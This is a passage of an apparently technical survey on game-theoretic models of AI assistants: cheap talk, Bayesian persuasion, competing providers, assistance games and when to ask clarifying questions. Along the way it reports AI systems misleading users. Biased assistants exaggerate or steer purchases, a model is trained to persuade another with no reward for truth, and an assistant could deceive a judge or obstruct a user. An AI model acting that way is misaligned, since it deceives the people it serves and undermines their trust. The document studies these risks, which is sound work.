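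The consensus game has many equilibria, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but so does their own game. They prove that its basic version has *n*! equilibria for *n* candidates, or 24 for four candidates, because the players can agree on any ranking. The added penalty rewards the players for having similar probabilities, but both could still give wrong answers high probability. Zhang and colleagues therefore rely, like Jacob and colleagues, on the model's initial policies to lead the search to a sensible result.

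Jacob and colleagues cite a guarantee that average joint play in the consensus game approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium of the game with penalties, so it is too strong to say that the game has no convergence guarantee. They also cite a proof that the latest policies converge if the penalty is changed slightly, although they didn't make that change in their experiments.

Zhang and colleagues report that their method reaches agreement about 30 times faster than the consensus game. In one example, their method needed about 100 rounds, while the consensus game needed 3,000. But Jacob and colleagues' program took about 40 microseconds per round, so its full 5,000 rounds took about 0.2 seconds per question.

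Average accuracy over eight combinations of test and model rose only slightly, from 59.0% with the consensus game to 60.1% with the new one. But on RACE-High with the larger model, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 60.3%.

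## Signalling games when their interests differ

In the train example, the model and the traveller succeed or fail together. But many assistants are run by companies that earn more when users buy more or stay longer. Users then have reason to doubt even a clear message, and some of the assistant's information may never reach them.

### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call messages cheap talk if sending them doesn't directly lower the sender's payoff and the receiver can't check them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model.

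Suppose a storage company's assistant has seen a user's files and knows how much space the user will need, from 0 to 1,000 gigabytes (GB). Let ω be the need and *a* the amount the user buys, both as fractions of 1,000 GB, with every ω between 0 and 1 equally likely. The payoffs are

user: −(*a* − ω)², assistant: −(*a* − ω − *b*)².

The user does best by buying exactly what they need. The assistant does best when the user buys a little more, and the bias *b* measures how much more. A bias of *b* = 0.05 corresponds to 50 GB.

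In equilibrium, the assistant can't state the exact need. If the user believed the figure, the assistant would do better by adding 50 GB. If the user expected this and subtracted 50 GB, the assistant would do better by adding 100 GB, and so on.

Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the state lies in. (Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum* (2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.) Vague messages can be credible because an assistant that wants to exaggerate slightly would have to name the next interval, which is usually too large an exaggeration.

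The user's best reply to an interval is to buy its midpoint. At a cut *t* between two intervals, the assistant must be indifferent between the purchases on either side, so its ideal purchase, *t* + *b*, has to lie halfway between them. It follows that each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. With *N* intervals, the first has length

[1 − 2*bN*(*N* − 1)] / *N*,

which has to be positive. For *b* = 0.05, three intervals are possible and four are not. The cuts are at about 0.133 and 0.467.

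| User's need | Message | User buys |
|---|---|---|
| Under 133 GB | "Small" | 67 GB |
| 133 to 467 GB | "Medium" | 300 GB |
| Over 467 GB | "Large" | 733 GB |

A user who needs 133 GB is on the first cut. The assistant's payoff is highest if this user buys 183 GB, which is about 117 GB from both 67 GB and 300 GB.

The user's typical (root-mean-square) error is about 126 GB, compared with 289 GB if the assistant says nothing useful. The vagueness also hurts the assistant, whose average loss is 0.018 but would be 0.0025 if it could state the exact need and the user believed it. Both players would prefer the truth, but the assistant cannot make an exact figure credible.

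With a larger bias, fewer intervals are possible. Two intervals require *b* to be below 0.25, so at 0.25 or more only babbling remains. At any smaller bias, there is an equilibrium for every number of intervals from one, which is babbling, up to the maximum. Crawford and Sobel show that, under further assumptions, before the state is known both players prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, but a model and its users may not find it by learning.

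### Where the bias comes from

For an assistant, *b* is the gap between what its training rewards and what is best for the user. Training might reward larger sales, longer visits or concessions in a negotiation. Rewarding users' approval can also create a gap, because people may approve of a pleasant falsehood.

A constant *b* is a fairly mild conflict, since the assistant still loses if the user buys far too much. If the assistant earned a plain commission on every gigabyte, it would always send whichever message led to the largest purchase, whatever the user needed. No two messages could then lead to different purchases, so the only equilibrium would be babbling.

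Evidence can get around this problem. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with games of verifiable disclosure, in which senders can withhold information but not lie. Suppose the assistant can show the user a record of how fast their files have grown. A sceptical user can assume they need the least storage consistent with what they have seen. The assistant then gains by showing anything that raises this estimate, which leads it to reveal everything. Making an assistant's claims easy to check can therefore help users more than a promise of honesty.

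### Announcing a rule in advance

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the sender commits to a rule for choosing messages before learning the state. The receiver knows the rule and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just decision and 0 otherwise, and both initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. Without further information, the judge acquits.

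The prosecutor's best rule is to say "guilty" about every guilty defendant and about 3/7 of the innocent ones. After hearing "guilty", the judge believes in guilt with probability

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5,

which is just enough to convict, if the judge settles ties that way. The judge convicts 60% of defendants although only 30% are guilty.

No rule can do better, because the judge's beliefs must average out to the starting belief of 0.3. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 when the judge's belief is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. Splitting 0.3 into a belief of 0 (with probability 0.4) and a belief of 0.5 (with probability 0.6) makes conviction as likely as possible, because the judge convicts only at the lowest belief that allows it. On a graph, the prosecutor's highest expected payoff is the height at 0.3 of the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the payoff function.

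The judge understands all this and still gains nothing. Half of the convictions and all of the acquittals are correct, so the judge is right 70% of the time, the same as if they acquitted everyone. Without commitment, the prosecutor would say "guilty" every time, the judge would ignore it, and nobody would be convicted.

In the storage example, commitment helps the user. If the user knows the assistant's rule, the user's choices are right on average, so the assistant's expected loss is the user's expected loss plus *b*², whatever the rule. The assistant therefore does best by committing to tell the exact truth. Whether users benefit from a company's power to commit depends on the company's payoffs. A company that shares most of the user's goal will use that power to become credible, while one that only wants the sale will use it to mislead users as often as they will tolerate.

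### Do fixed weights count as commitment?

Researchers disagree about whether commitment or cheap talk better describes a deployed assistant. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) treat releasing a model with fixed weights as commitment. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) prefer cheap talk, because an assistant speaks after seeing the relevant facts and can't bind itself to a policy that outsiders have verified.

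Fixed weights meet only part of what Bayesian persuasion requires. They prevent the policy from changing during a conversation. But Kamenica's (2019) review of the theory describes receivers who understand how the information is generated, and users can't work out a policy by inspecting billions of parameters. Collina and colleagues reply that users know a policy indirectly, from which product they are using and how it has answered them and others before.

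How well this works depends on how quickly users would notice a change. Suppose a paid upgrade suits 30% of users, and a company's assistant follows the prosecutor's rule when recommending it. Then 60% of users buy it, half of whom don't need it. If the company secretly starts recommending the upgrade to everyone, all users buy it until they notice, and 70% of them don't need it. A consumer group that checks 100 purchases can easily tell 50% from 70%, but someone who buys one upgrade every few years can't. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists reputation and repeated interaction among the other possible sources of credibility. Both require someone to keep track of past recommendations.

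*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies the cases in between. With some probability the message follows the announced rule, and otherwise the sender chooses it freely. The receiver can't tell which has happened.

In the upgrade example, suppose the assistant follows the announced rule 80% of the time and otherwise always recommends buying. The company can make up for this by announcing a stricter rule, under which the assistant recommends the upgrade to only 2/7 of the users it doesn't suit. Users still buy 60% of the time. This works as long as the assistant follows the rule at least 4/7 of the time, or about 57%. Below that, even a perfectly honest rule can't make a recommendation credible, and sales fall to zero. A company may therefore lose trust gradually and see no effect on sales until they collapse.

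### Training a model to persuade

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one language model, the sender, to win another's support for disputed claims. The claims came from four collections of human arguments, including a forum where people invite others to change their minds. The second model, the receiver, rates its position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", and the sender's reward is the rise in that score.

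The sender was Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. Cheng and You trained it on about 2,700 examples against a single receiver, Llama-3.1-8B, whose parameters never changed. They then tested it on 475 examples, with that receiver and two others not used in training. The table shows the average rise in the receiver's score with one of their two training algorithms. The other gave similar results.

| Receiver | One round, before training | One round, after | Three rounds, before training | Three rounds, after |
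|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Training helped with all three receivers, so the sender didn't just learn the quirks of one. But the choice of receiver mattered much more than training. The untrained sender moved Mistral-7B by 1.21 points in one round and Llama-3.1-8B not at all. Larger models also persuaded better without training. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest tested, moved Llama-3.1-8B by 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 in three.

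Cheng and You present this as Bayesian persuasion, but in their training, unlike in the theory, the receiver doesn't know the sender's policy and never becomes more suspicious of it. The sender therefore learns a best reply to a fixed receiver, while GAIA's persuader faced a resister that was also learning. The reward also has no term for truth or for the receiver's benefit, although Cheng and You describe their framework as focused on truthful persuasion.

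The size of the effects also suggests that the receivers were not fully rational. A rational receiver's beliefs must average to its starting belief, so a sender can gain only by pushing those beliefs just past the points where the receiver's choice changes. If the receiver always picks the step on the scale nearest to its average estimate, this can raise its average score by at most one point. DeepSeek-R1's 1.27-point effect exceeds that limit. The receiver was probably more credulous than the theory assumes, or its initial views were wrong on average.

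Forty-five participants read 149 transcripts and judged the receiver's decisions. Cheng and You conclude that the receiver changed its views in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. That supports using it as a rough stand-in for a person, but no one in these experiments tried to persuade people, so they don't show how far the trained sender would change a person's views.

### Are model advisers more honest than theory predicts?

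Hasani Balyani and colleagues used the storage problem's payoffs to test language models' honesty. They told each model the true state, its own bias and both players' payoffs, and asked it for a single message. They tested eight models at five levels of bias, with 200 states for each combination. They used neutral prompts, prompts to maximise the model's own payoff, and prompts that stressed honesty. With later additions, the study covers 39,569 messages.

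The receiver was a statistical program that learned from the recorded messages which state each one tended to indicate, and acted on that. The score is the share of the uncertainty about the state that a message removes, from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. The averages below leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its replies.

| Bias *b* | Most intervals possible | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
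|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much as the most informative equilibrium allows. They revealed somewhat less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but still far more than the equilibrium allows. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. According to Hasani Balyani and colleagues, people in laboratory experiments also often reveal more than they would in equilibrium.

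Messages can be more informative without being more honest. The models usually stated the true value plus their bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their figures were within 0.002 of ω + *b*. The statistical receiver learned to subtract the bias and recovered the true value, so a constant exaggeration scores as nearly full revelation. Someone who took the figure literally at *b* = 0.12 would buy up to 120 GB too much.

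Even so, this literal reader would do better than a user in equilibrium. Their average squared loss would be at most 0.0144, compared with 0.0352 for the user in the two-interval equilibrium. Believing an adviser who exaggerates slightly can be better than an equilibrium in which precise statements are no longer credible, but it stops being safe once the adviser learns how much people will believe.

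The models may have written down the purchase they wanted without thinking about how the receiver would react. Or they may treat lying as lowering their payoff. If the sender's payoff includes a penalty of *k*(*m* − ω)² for stating a figure *m*, the game has an equilibrium in which the sender always exaggerates by *b*/*k* and the receiver subtracts that amount. With *k* = 1 the exaggeration is *b*, so both explanations predict the same messages and the experiment can't separate them.

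When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, four reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, stated a correct equilibrium interval in 20% to 99% of their messages. The other four models almost never did. The reasoning models may have remembered the formula instead of working it out. When the hint gave an impossible number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly stated the true intervals, in 9% to 35% of its messages.

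They nearly got this result wrong because their planned decoder misread messages that named an interval. GPT-5.5 seemed to use only two intervals when it had written out all seven correctly. They found the mistake by checking the message text directly.

The benchmark also gives the models no reason to be vague. A receiver that has already learned to correct for exaggeration can recover the truth from an exact figure, and the sender then loses only *b*². Using the equilibrium intervals instead adds the receiver's error to the sender's loss. Accordingly, the hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The models were informative when this also reduced their own loss, so the result is little evidence of how they would behave if hiding information reduced it instead. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge this and propose testing that case next.

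### Competing assistants

Collina and colleagues ask whether users could get honest advice from several biased assistants. In their game, the providers are the leaders and the user is the follower. Each provider commits to a policy for its assistant. The user learns these policies, talks to the assistants and then acts. The user's payoff *U* and each provider's payoff *U*ᵢ range from 0 to 1 and depend on the user's action *a* and the state *y*.

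The main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs is close to the user's payoff. There must be weights *w*ᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *U*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε for every action *a* and state *y*.

Providers' preferences can be close to the user's on average even when no single provider's are. In a medical example, several companies' models all prefer better treatments, but each also favours its own company's drugs. These biases towards their own companies' drugs cancel in the average.

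Suppose also that an assistant with exactly the user's payoff could teach the user the best action. Call the user's expected payoff with that assistant *U*\*. Then in every Nash equilibrium among the providers, the user gets at least *U*\* − 2ε.

If one provider switches to the fully helpful policy, the user can rely on that assistant alone and get *U*\*, and the resulting actions are the same whichever provider switches. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching, so the weighted average of their payoffs doesn't rise. That average is within ε of the user's payoff, apart from the constant, so the user's equilibrium payoff can't be more than 2ε below *U*\*.

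In a variant, the user tests all the assistants and then uses only the best one. The guarantee is again *U*\* − 2ε, but it now holds whether or not a helpful assistant could teach the user the best action.

The providers also have to take each other into account. In another courtroom example, the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge gets 2 for a just decision and 1 for an unjust one. The prosecutor gets 2 for convicting the guilty, 1 for convicting the innocent and 0 for an acquittal. The defence lawyer gets 2 for acquitting the innocent, 1 for acquitting the guilty and 0 for a conviction. The two lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's, so the condition holds exactly, apart from scale.

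If each adviser ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer says "innocent" about every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. The judge's average payoff is 5/3, the same as with no advice. But once the prosecutor takes the defence lawyer's policy into account, revealing the truth raises the prosecutor's payoff from 2/3 to 4/3, because the judge then convicts every guilty defendant. In equilibrium, the judge's payoff rises to 2.

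If a second prosecutor replaces the defence lawyer, both prosecutors can stay silent. The judge then convicts everyone and gets 5/3, and neither prosecutor gains by revealing anything. Even a hundred prosecutors would not change this, because no weighted combination of their payoffs equals the judge's. Assistants from different companies are in the same position if every company earns more when users buy.

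Collina and colleagues also consider providers who all aim at the user's payoff but miss it at random. Independent errors cancel in a large enough group. With ten actions and ten states, their formula requires 415 providers to guarantee ε = 0.1 with 95% probability, although fewer may be enough in practice. Companies that train on similar data and copy each other's methods will also share errors, and adding more companies doesn't cancel those.

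To test the condition, they asked GPT-4.1-mini to rate ethical scenarios and films under 100 variations of a prompt, each standing for a provider. The best weighted average of the ratings had a squared error 52% lower than the best single variation on the ethical scenarios and 71% lower on the films. This is encouraging, but all the "providers" were one model, and the "user" in the ethics test was the same model with the original prompt. On the films, the plain average did worse than the best single variation, which suggests that the variations shared some errors. The test also measured only average error, while the theorem requires a small error for every action and state.

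They also computed equilibria for small games with up to six providers. The user always got at least the guaranteed payoff and often more, and in most cases adding a second provider improved the outcome significantly. These simulations assumed that the user replied optimally.

In the proof, the user acts differently when a provider becomes more helpful, but real users may not. If the judge listens only to the prosecutor out of habit, the defence lawyer's honesty has no effect, the prosecutor stays silent, and the judge is back at 5/3. The model also leaves out the profit that real companies make from being chosen. That profit would strengthen the incentive to be honest if users could recognise good advice, and weaken it if they prefer the assistant that agrees with them.

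Collina and colleagues prove a theorem for an imperfect user, who reports their beliefs honestly and usually picks the better action, assuming that what the user and the assistants know overlaps in a suitable way. The bound is so loose that, with ten actions and ε = 0, it takes more than a billion billion rounds of conversation to guarantee that the user ends up within half the payoff scale of the optimum. Users may do far better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for conversations of realistic length.

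## Assistance games, in which only the user knows the goal

In most of the signalling games above, the assistant had the information and the user had to interpret its messages. In an assistance game, only the user knows the goal, and the assistant has to infer it from what the user says and does. This is a common-interest game because both players receive the user's payoff from the outcome, which depends on that goal.

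Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this version of the game in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. (Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone is trying to achieve from how they behave.)

### A goal drawn at the start

As in the earlier description of hidden intent, a chance move first draws the goal *g*, here with probability *P*(*g*). The user's policy π₁(*x* | *s*, *g*) can depend on it, while the model's policy π₂(*y* | *s*) depends only on the transcript. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, define a version for conversations. When a conversation *z* ends, both players get

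*R*(*z*, *g*) = *G*(*z*, *g*) − *C*(*z*),

where *G* is how well the outcome serves a user with goal *g*, and *C* is the user's effort in reading questions, writing answers and dealing with wrong actions. The players try to maximise the average of *R* over goals and conversations.

If developers fix the user policy, only one learner remains, as with any fixed user. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, call the resulting problem an assistance POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the learner can't see the whole state and has to act on a belief. Here the belief *b* gives a probability for each goal, and Bayes' rule updates it after each user message *x*:

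*b*_new(*g*) ∝ *b*(*g*) · π₁(*x* | *s*, *g*).

A reply can both move the conversation towards a good outcome and change the information the model has on the next turn. A complete plan would therefore have to cover every belief the model might reach during the conversation. Open-ended language allows far too many of these beliefs, so all the methods below use approximations.

The update leaves out the assistant's own actions. If it included them, an assistant that has done nothing so far might take its own inactivity as evidence that the user has a goal they need no help with (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024, *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*).

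### Why the user has to expect the inference

The assistant's best reply to a fixed user policy may not be part of the best pair of policies. Suppose a user edits the first paragraph of a long document by hand and asks the assistant to edit the rest the same way. Half of all users want only the spelling corrected, and the other half also want long sentences split. The first paragraph has no long sentences, so both kinds of user edit it identically. A later paragraph has one, but finding that paragraph takes effort, which lowers the reward by 0.05.

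A user who edits as if working alone starts at the top. The assistant then learns nothing about long sentences and guesses right half the time, for a payoff of 0.5. If the user picks the later paragraph and the assistant draws the right conclusion, the payoff is 0.95. But a user who expects the assistant to ignore the edits does better to start at the top, which takes less effort. The outcome in which the user starts at the top and the assistant ignores the edits is therefore also an equilibrium, like babbling in a signalling game.

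The assistant's conclusion also depends on what it believes about the user. A user who leaves the long sentence whole may have overlooked it. But if the assistant knows that the user chose this paragraph to show what they want, the untouched sentence is a clear instruction to leave such sentences alone.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that, in general, when both policies in an assistance game are optimal, the human chooses actions partly to teach, and the assistant takes this into account when interpreting them. Each policy is defined in terms of the other, so the solution is a fixed point of a pair of equations. An algorithm that uses this structure is exponentially faster than the plain reduction to a POMDP, but still too slow to run while a person waits. The paper solves the full game exactly for problems in which one step can resolve all of the assistant's uncertainty.

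Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that, besides the problem of speed, equilibria may assume more game-theoretic reasoning than people do. They therefore use a simpler, fixed model of the user, who makes a plan for both players and mentions only part of it. Their program lists the possible goals, computes a plan for each, and uses a language model to judge how likely the user's words would be under each plan. It combines this with evidence from the user's actions, then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. If a user puts three plates on a table and asks for forks and knives, the plates help the program infer how many of each are needed.

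They report that this program was more accurate and more helpful than GPT-4V, and that its inferences closely matched those of human raters. But the program could check every goal on the list, because one test environment had only four goals and the other had at most twelve tasks.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose that, of the people who tell an assistant "Fix my introduction", half want errors corrected, 30% want the text shortened and 20% want it made more formal. If the assistant can make only one attempt, it should correct the errors, which succeeds half the time.

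Alternatively, it can first ask whether the user only wants errors corrected. Half the users say yes, and the assistant then succeeds. The other half say no. Of these, 60% want the text shortened, so the assistant shortens it. The overall chance of success is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

The question raises the chance of success by 0.3, so it is worth asking when doing so lowers the user's payoff by less than 0.3. This gain is called the value of information. In general, it is the average payoff of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the payoff of the best action now.

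| Question | Chance of success after the answer | Gain | Information in the answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the errors? | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| Should it be shorter? | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| Should it be more formal? | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| Which of the three? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.49 |

Many methods instead choose the question that most reduces uncertainty, which the last column measures. The first two questions are equally useful even though the first provides more information. The gap between information and usefulness can be much larger. If half of all users prefer British date formats, asking about them provides a full bit of information, but the answer is useless if the introduction contains no dates.

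If asking carries no penalty and the assistant's beliefs are correct, asking can't lower its expected payoff, because it can ignore the answer. But if users leave one question in five unanswered and the assistant then acts on its best guess, the gain from the first question drops from 0.3 to 0.24.

The calculation changes more when users can correct a bad attempt. Suppose a question lowers the payoff by 0.1, and a correction lowers it by *c* but reveals exactly what the user wants. Acting at once leads to a correction half the time, so its expected payoff is 1 − 0.5*c*. Asking the first question reduces the chance of a correction to 20%, so its expected payoff is 0.9 − 0.2*c*. The assistant should therefore ask only if *c* exceeds 1/3. Rejecting a draft may lower the payoff by only 0.2, in which case the assistant should write one straight away. If the assistant is about to send the text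 to an employer, a mistake does far more harm and the question is worth asking.

### Calculating the value in a conversation

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply this rule to language models in a method called REVOIR, which requires no further training. In their question-answering test, it works as follows before each reply:

1. A language model proposes five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. The rescaled scores serve as the belief.
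2. The model writes five possible questions and simulates an answer to each question for every hypothesis. It updates the belief after each simulated answer, writes a reply and scores how well that reply would serve the user.
3. The program subtracts the costs and compares the best question with answering now. It asks only if the question has the higher value.

The user sets a budget for how many words they are willing to read and write per message. The penalty is zero for messages within the budget and rises to 1 at twice the budget. REVOIR assumes it will act immediately after the next answer, so it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another.

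They tested it on ambiguous factual questions with GPT-4o-mini as the user. The table shows results for a small assistant, Llama-3.1-8B, when its first answer ended the conversation. A language model scored correctness from 0 to 1. ReAct is a common way of prompting a model to reason before it acts.

| Method | Questions asked | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 |
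| Information gain, smallest word budget | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| Information gain, largest word budget | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Model that sees the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 |

Choosing questions by their value works better than choosing them by information gain, but its advantage over ordinary reasoning is much smaller for this model. With a medium budget, REVOIR asked 4.0 questions and scored 0.544, barely more than ReAct, while using over six times as many tokens. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report a clearer advantage with two larger models, which rarely asked questions when ReAct was used to prompt them to reason.

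When users could correct answers, REVOIR with the largest budget asked 2.6 questions instead of 5.6 and needed 1.3 corrections. The calculation with *c* predicts this shift. The information-gain version still asked 8.5 questions and needed 1.7 corrections.

But corrections help only if users notice mistakes. Nine people read logged conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but with only 8 of its 18 rejections. Several of the answers they accepted looked fine but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users who miss such errors won't correct them, so an assistant that acts first and waits for complaints may do worse in practice than in simulation.

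In a second test, also with simulated users, the assistant planned cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call testing with real users an important next step.

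The best strategy depends heavily on the cost term. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher when it answered directly, with some reasoning, than with any method that asked questions. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed actors from several versions of the film. The judge didn't penalise the extra length, so the model could score well by covering every possible meaning of the question.

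### Learning to adjust to the cost

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, include length in the payoff. Their assistant can guess one meaning, answer several, or ask a question, and its reward is

accuracy − α · (number of questions) − β · (number of words in the final answer).

Asking a question is better than answering directly when α is less than δ, the average number of points the question would add to accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. A longer answer that covers several meanings is better than a short one when β*m* is less than the gain in accuracy, where *m* is the number of added words. The prompt includes α and β, so one model can learn to ask a driver a short question and give someone at a desk a longer answer.

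Despite the name "self-play", only the assistant learns. The user is a fixed model that knows the intended meaning.

Training the assistant on whichever conversations scored highest would teach it to guess, because some guesses are right by luck. Berant and colleagues therefore average the reward of each strategy, such as "ask, then answer", over all the meanings a question could have. They choose the best strategy for the given penalties, then fine-tune the assistant on the best conversations that followed it. They repeat this three times.

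On ambiguous general-knowledge questions, training raised the accuracy of Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model, from 14.3 points when it answered directly to 19.9. Fine-tuning on direct answers alone reached 16.4, so about two points of the 5.6-point gain came from learning the expected style of answer. On ambiguous questions about financial documents that only the assistant could see, the trained model scored 65.7, and the untrained model scored 62.7 when it always asked a question. After penalties, the trained model's reward was 54.3 and the untrained model's was 45.5.

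The trained model also asked for clarification less often when doing so was penalized. On general-knowledge questions, it asked in 55% of conversations when there was no penalty and in 18% when each clarifying question carried a 20-point penalty. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the same instructions without this training, asked more often when penalized, rising from 24% to 50%. The trained model also adjusted sensibly to penalties it had not seen in training.

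Someone still has to supply the costs. Berant and colleagues leave it to future work to infer them from users' preferences or feedback. Until then, if a developer sets α too low, the assistant will ask too many questions, however well it maximises the reward.

### Houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues tested assistance games on a larger scale, though in the building game Minecraft rather than in chat. The user sees a blueprint of a house and the assistant doesn't. Both can place and break blocks, and both gain 1 point for each correct change and lose 1 for each incorrect one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier studies of assistance games had used fewer than 20 goals.

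An assistant trained with PPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, hardly helped the user. Early in training, most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues note that this changes the game and could be dangerous. An assistant that gets no reward for the user's blocks may gain by keeping the user from placing them.

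The AssistanceZero algorithm separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the user will do next. A search program uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves, and the network learns from the result. In tests with a simulated user, the assistant built 26% of the house, and the user needed 179 actions instead of 245. An assistant that imitated an expert human helper built 3%, and the user still needed 241.

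The assistant also helped real people, who needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the user broke one of the extra blocks, it would remove the other extra blocks itself.

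This is good evidence that assistants can act well under uncertainty about a huge number of goals. But in Minecraft, a program can compare every block with the blueprint, while a chat has no such blueprint. Much of what the user does to build the house in Minecraft also reveals the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare their assistant with one trained by RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to Minecraft.

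They sketch how the method could extend to chat. Written task descriptions would serve as goals, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. They argue that such an assistant would have less incentive to deceive than one trained by RLHF, because fooling the user would not improve its score. But an assistant that can fool the judge still has an incentive to do so, so the advantage depends on the judge knowing things that the user doesn't, such as the results of hidden tests for a piece of code.

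### Learning together over many rounds

These methods all train or plan against a given user policy. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove what the user and assistant can achieve if both learn. In each of *T* rounds, the user sees their current preference *g*ₜ and chooses one of a finite number of actions, which can be words. The assistant sees this action but not the preference, and chooses an action of its own. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1, which the assistant also observes. The preferences can change from round to round, but their sequence is fixed before play begins.

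They measure success by the α-assistance regret (this α has nothing to do with the cost of a question):

α · (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward the players received).

For α = 1 − 1/*e*, or about 0.63, their algorithms keep this regret to order *T*^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but it is measured against only 63% of the best pair's reward. If that pair would have earned 0.9 per round, the guaranteed average reward approaches 0.57.

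The factor of 0.63 comes from the difficulty of choosing what the words should mean. An assistant policy works like a menu, with one response for each word, and the user picks the word whose response suits them best. Finding the menu that serves the most preferences is at least as hard as the well-known problem of covering as many items as possible with a limited number of sets. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

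The players also have to coordinate. In this method, the user plans a good pair of policies, one for each player, from the preferences so far and follows their own. The assistant isn't told its policy. It learns by trial and error which response to each word earns the most reward, and what it has learned becomes misleading when the user changes what the words mean. The total regret is therefore at most the sum of the regret of the user's plan, the assistant's losses while it catches up with changes to that plan, and a small allowance for bad luck.

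For this reason, the user should rarely change policy, while the assistant should adapt quickly. An assistant following *p* policy changes has regret of order √(*Tp*). The user changes policy about √*T* times, so the regret is of order *T*^(3/4). If the players agree on a code beforehand, the user can announce each new policy so the assistant doesn't have to infer it. This reduces the regret to order √*T*, again apart from logarithmic factors.

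The theorem is far from describing a chat. It covers rounds of one message and one reply, each chosen from a finite list, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave longer interactions about the same preference to future work. The assistant has to observe the reward each round, whereas most users never say how useful a reply was. The user also has to run an optimisation algorithm over all their past preferences. The bound grows with the number of actions. With ten words, ten responses and a hidden constant of 1, the *T*^(3/4) bound gives no useful guarantee until more than 100 trillion rounds have passed. In one respect, though, the problem is harder than in a real chat, because the words start out with no meaning.

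The theorem holds only if the sequence of preferences is fixed in advance. If an adversary can choose each preference after seeing how the players have behaved, no algorithm can make the average regret approach zero. With three preferences and two words, the adversary can make the players lose at least 1/6 per round compared with the best fixed pair. Real users are not adversaries, but an assistant can influence what they want later, and the theorem excludes that case too.

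### When the user model is wrong

In practice, someone has to supply π₁, and an assistant with a wrong user model can become confident without good reason. In the "Fix my introduction" example, suppose the assistant assumes that 90% of the users who want a shorter or more formal text will say so. It then assigns a probability of 0.91 to a plain request meaning "correct the errors". Even the question that identifies the goal exactly appears to gain only 0.09, which is less than the 0.1 penalty for asking.

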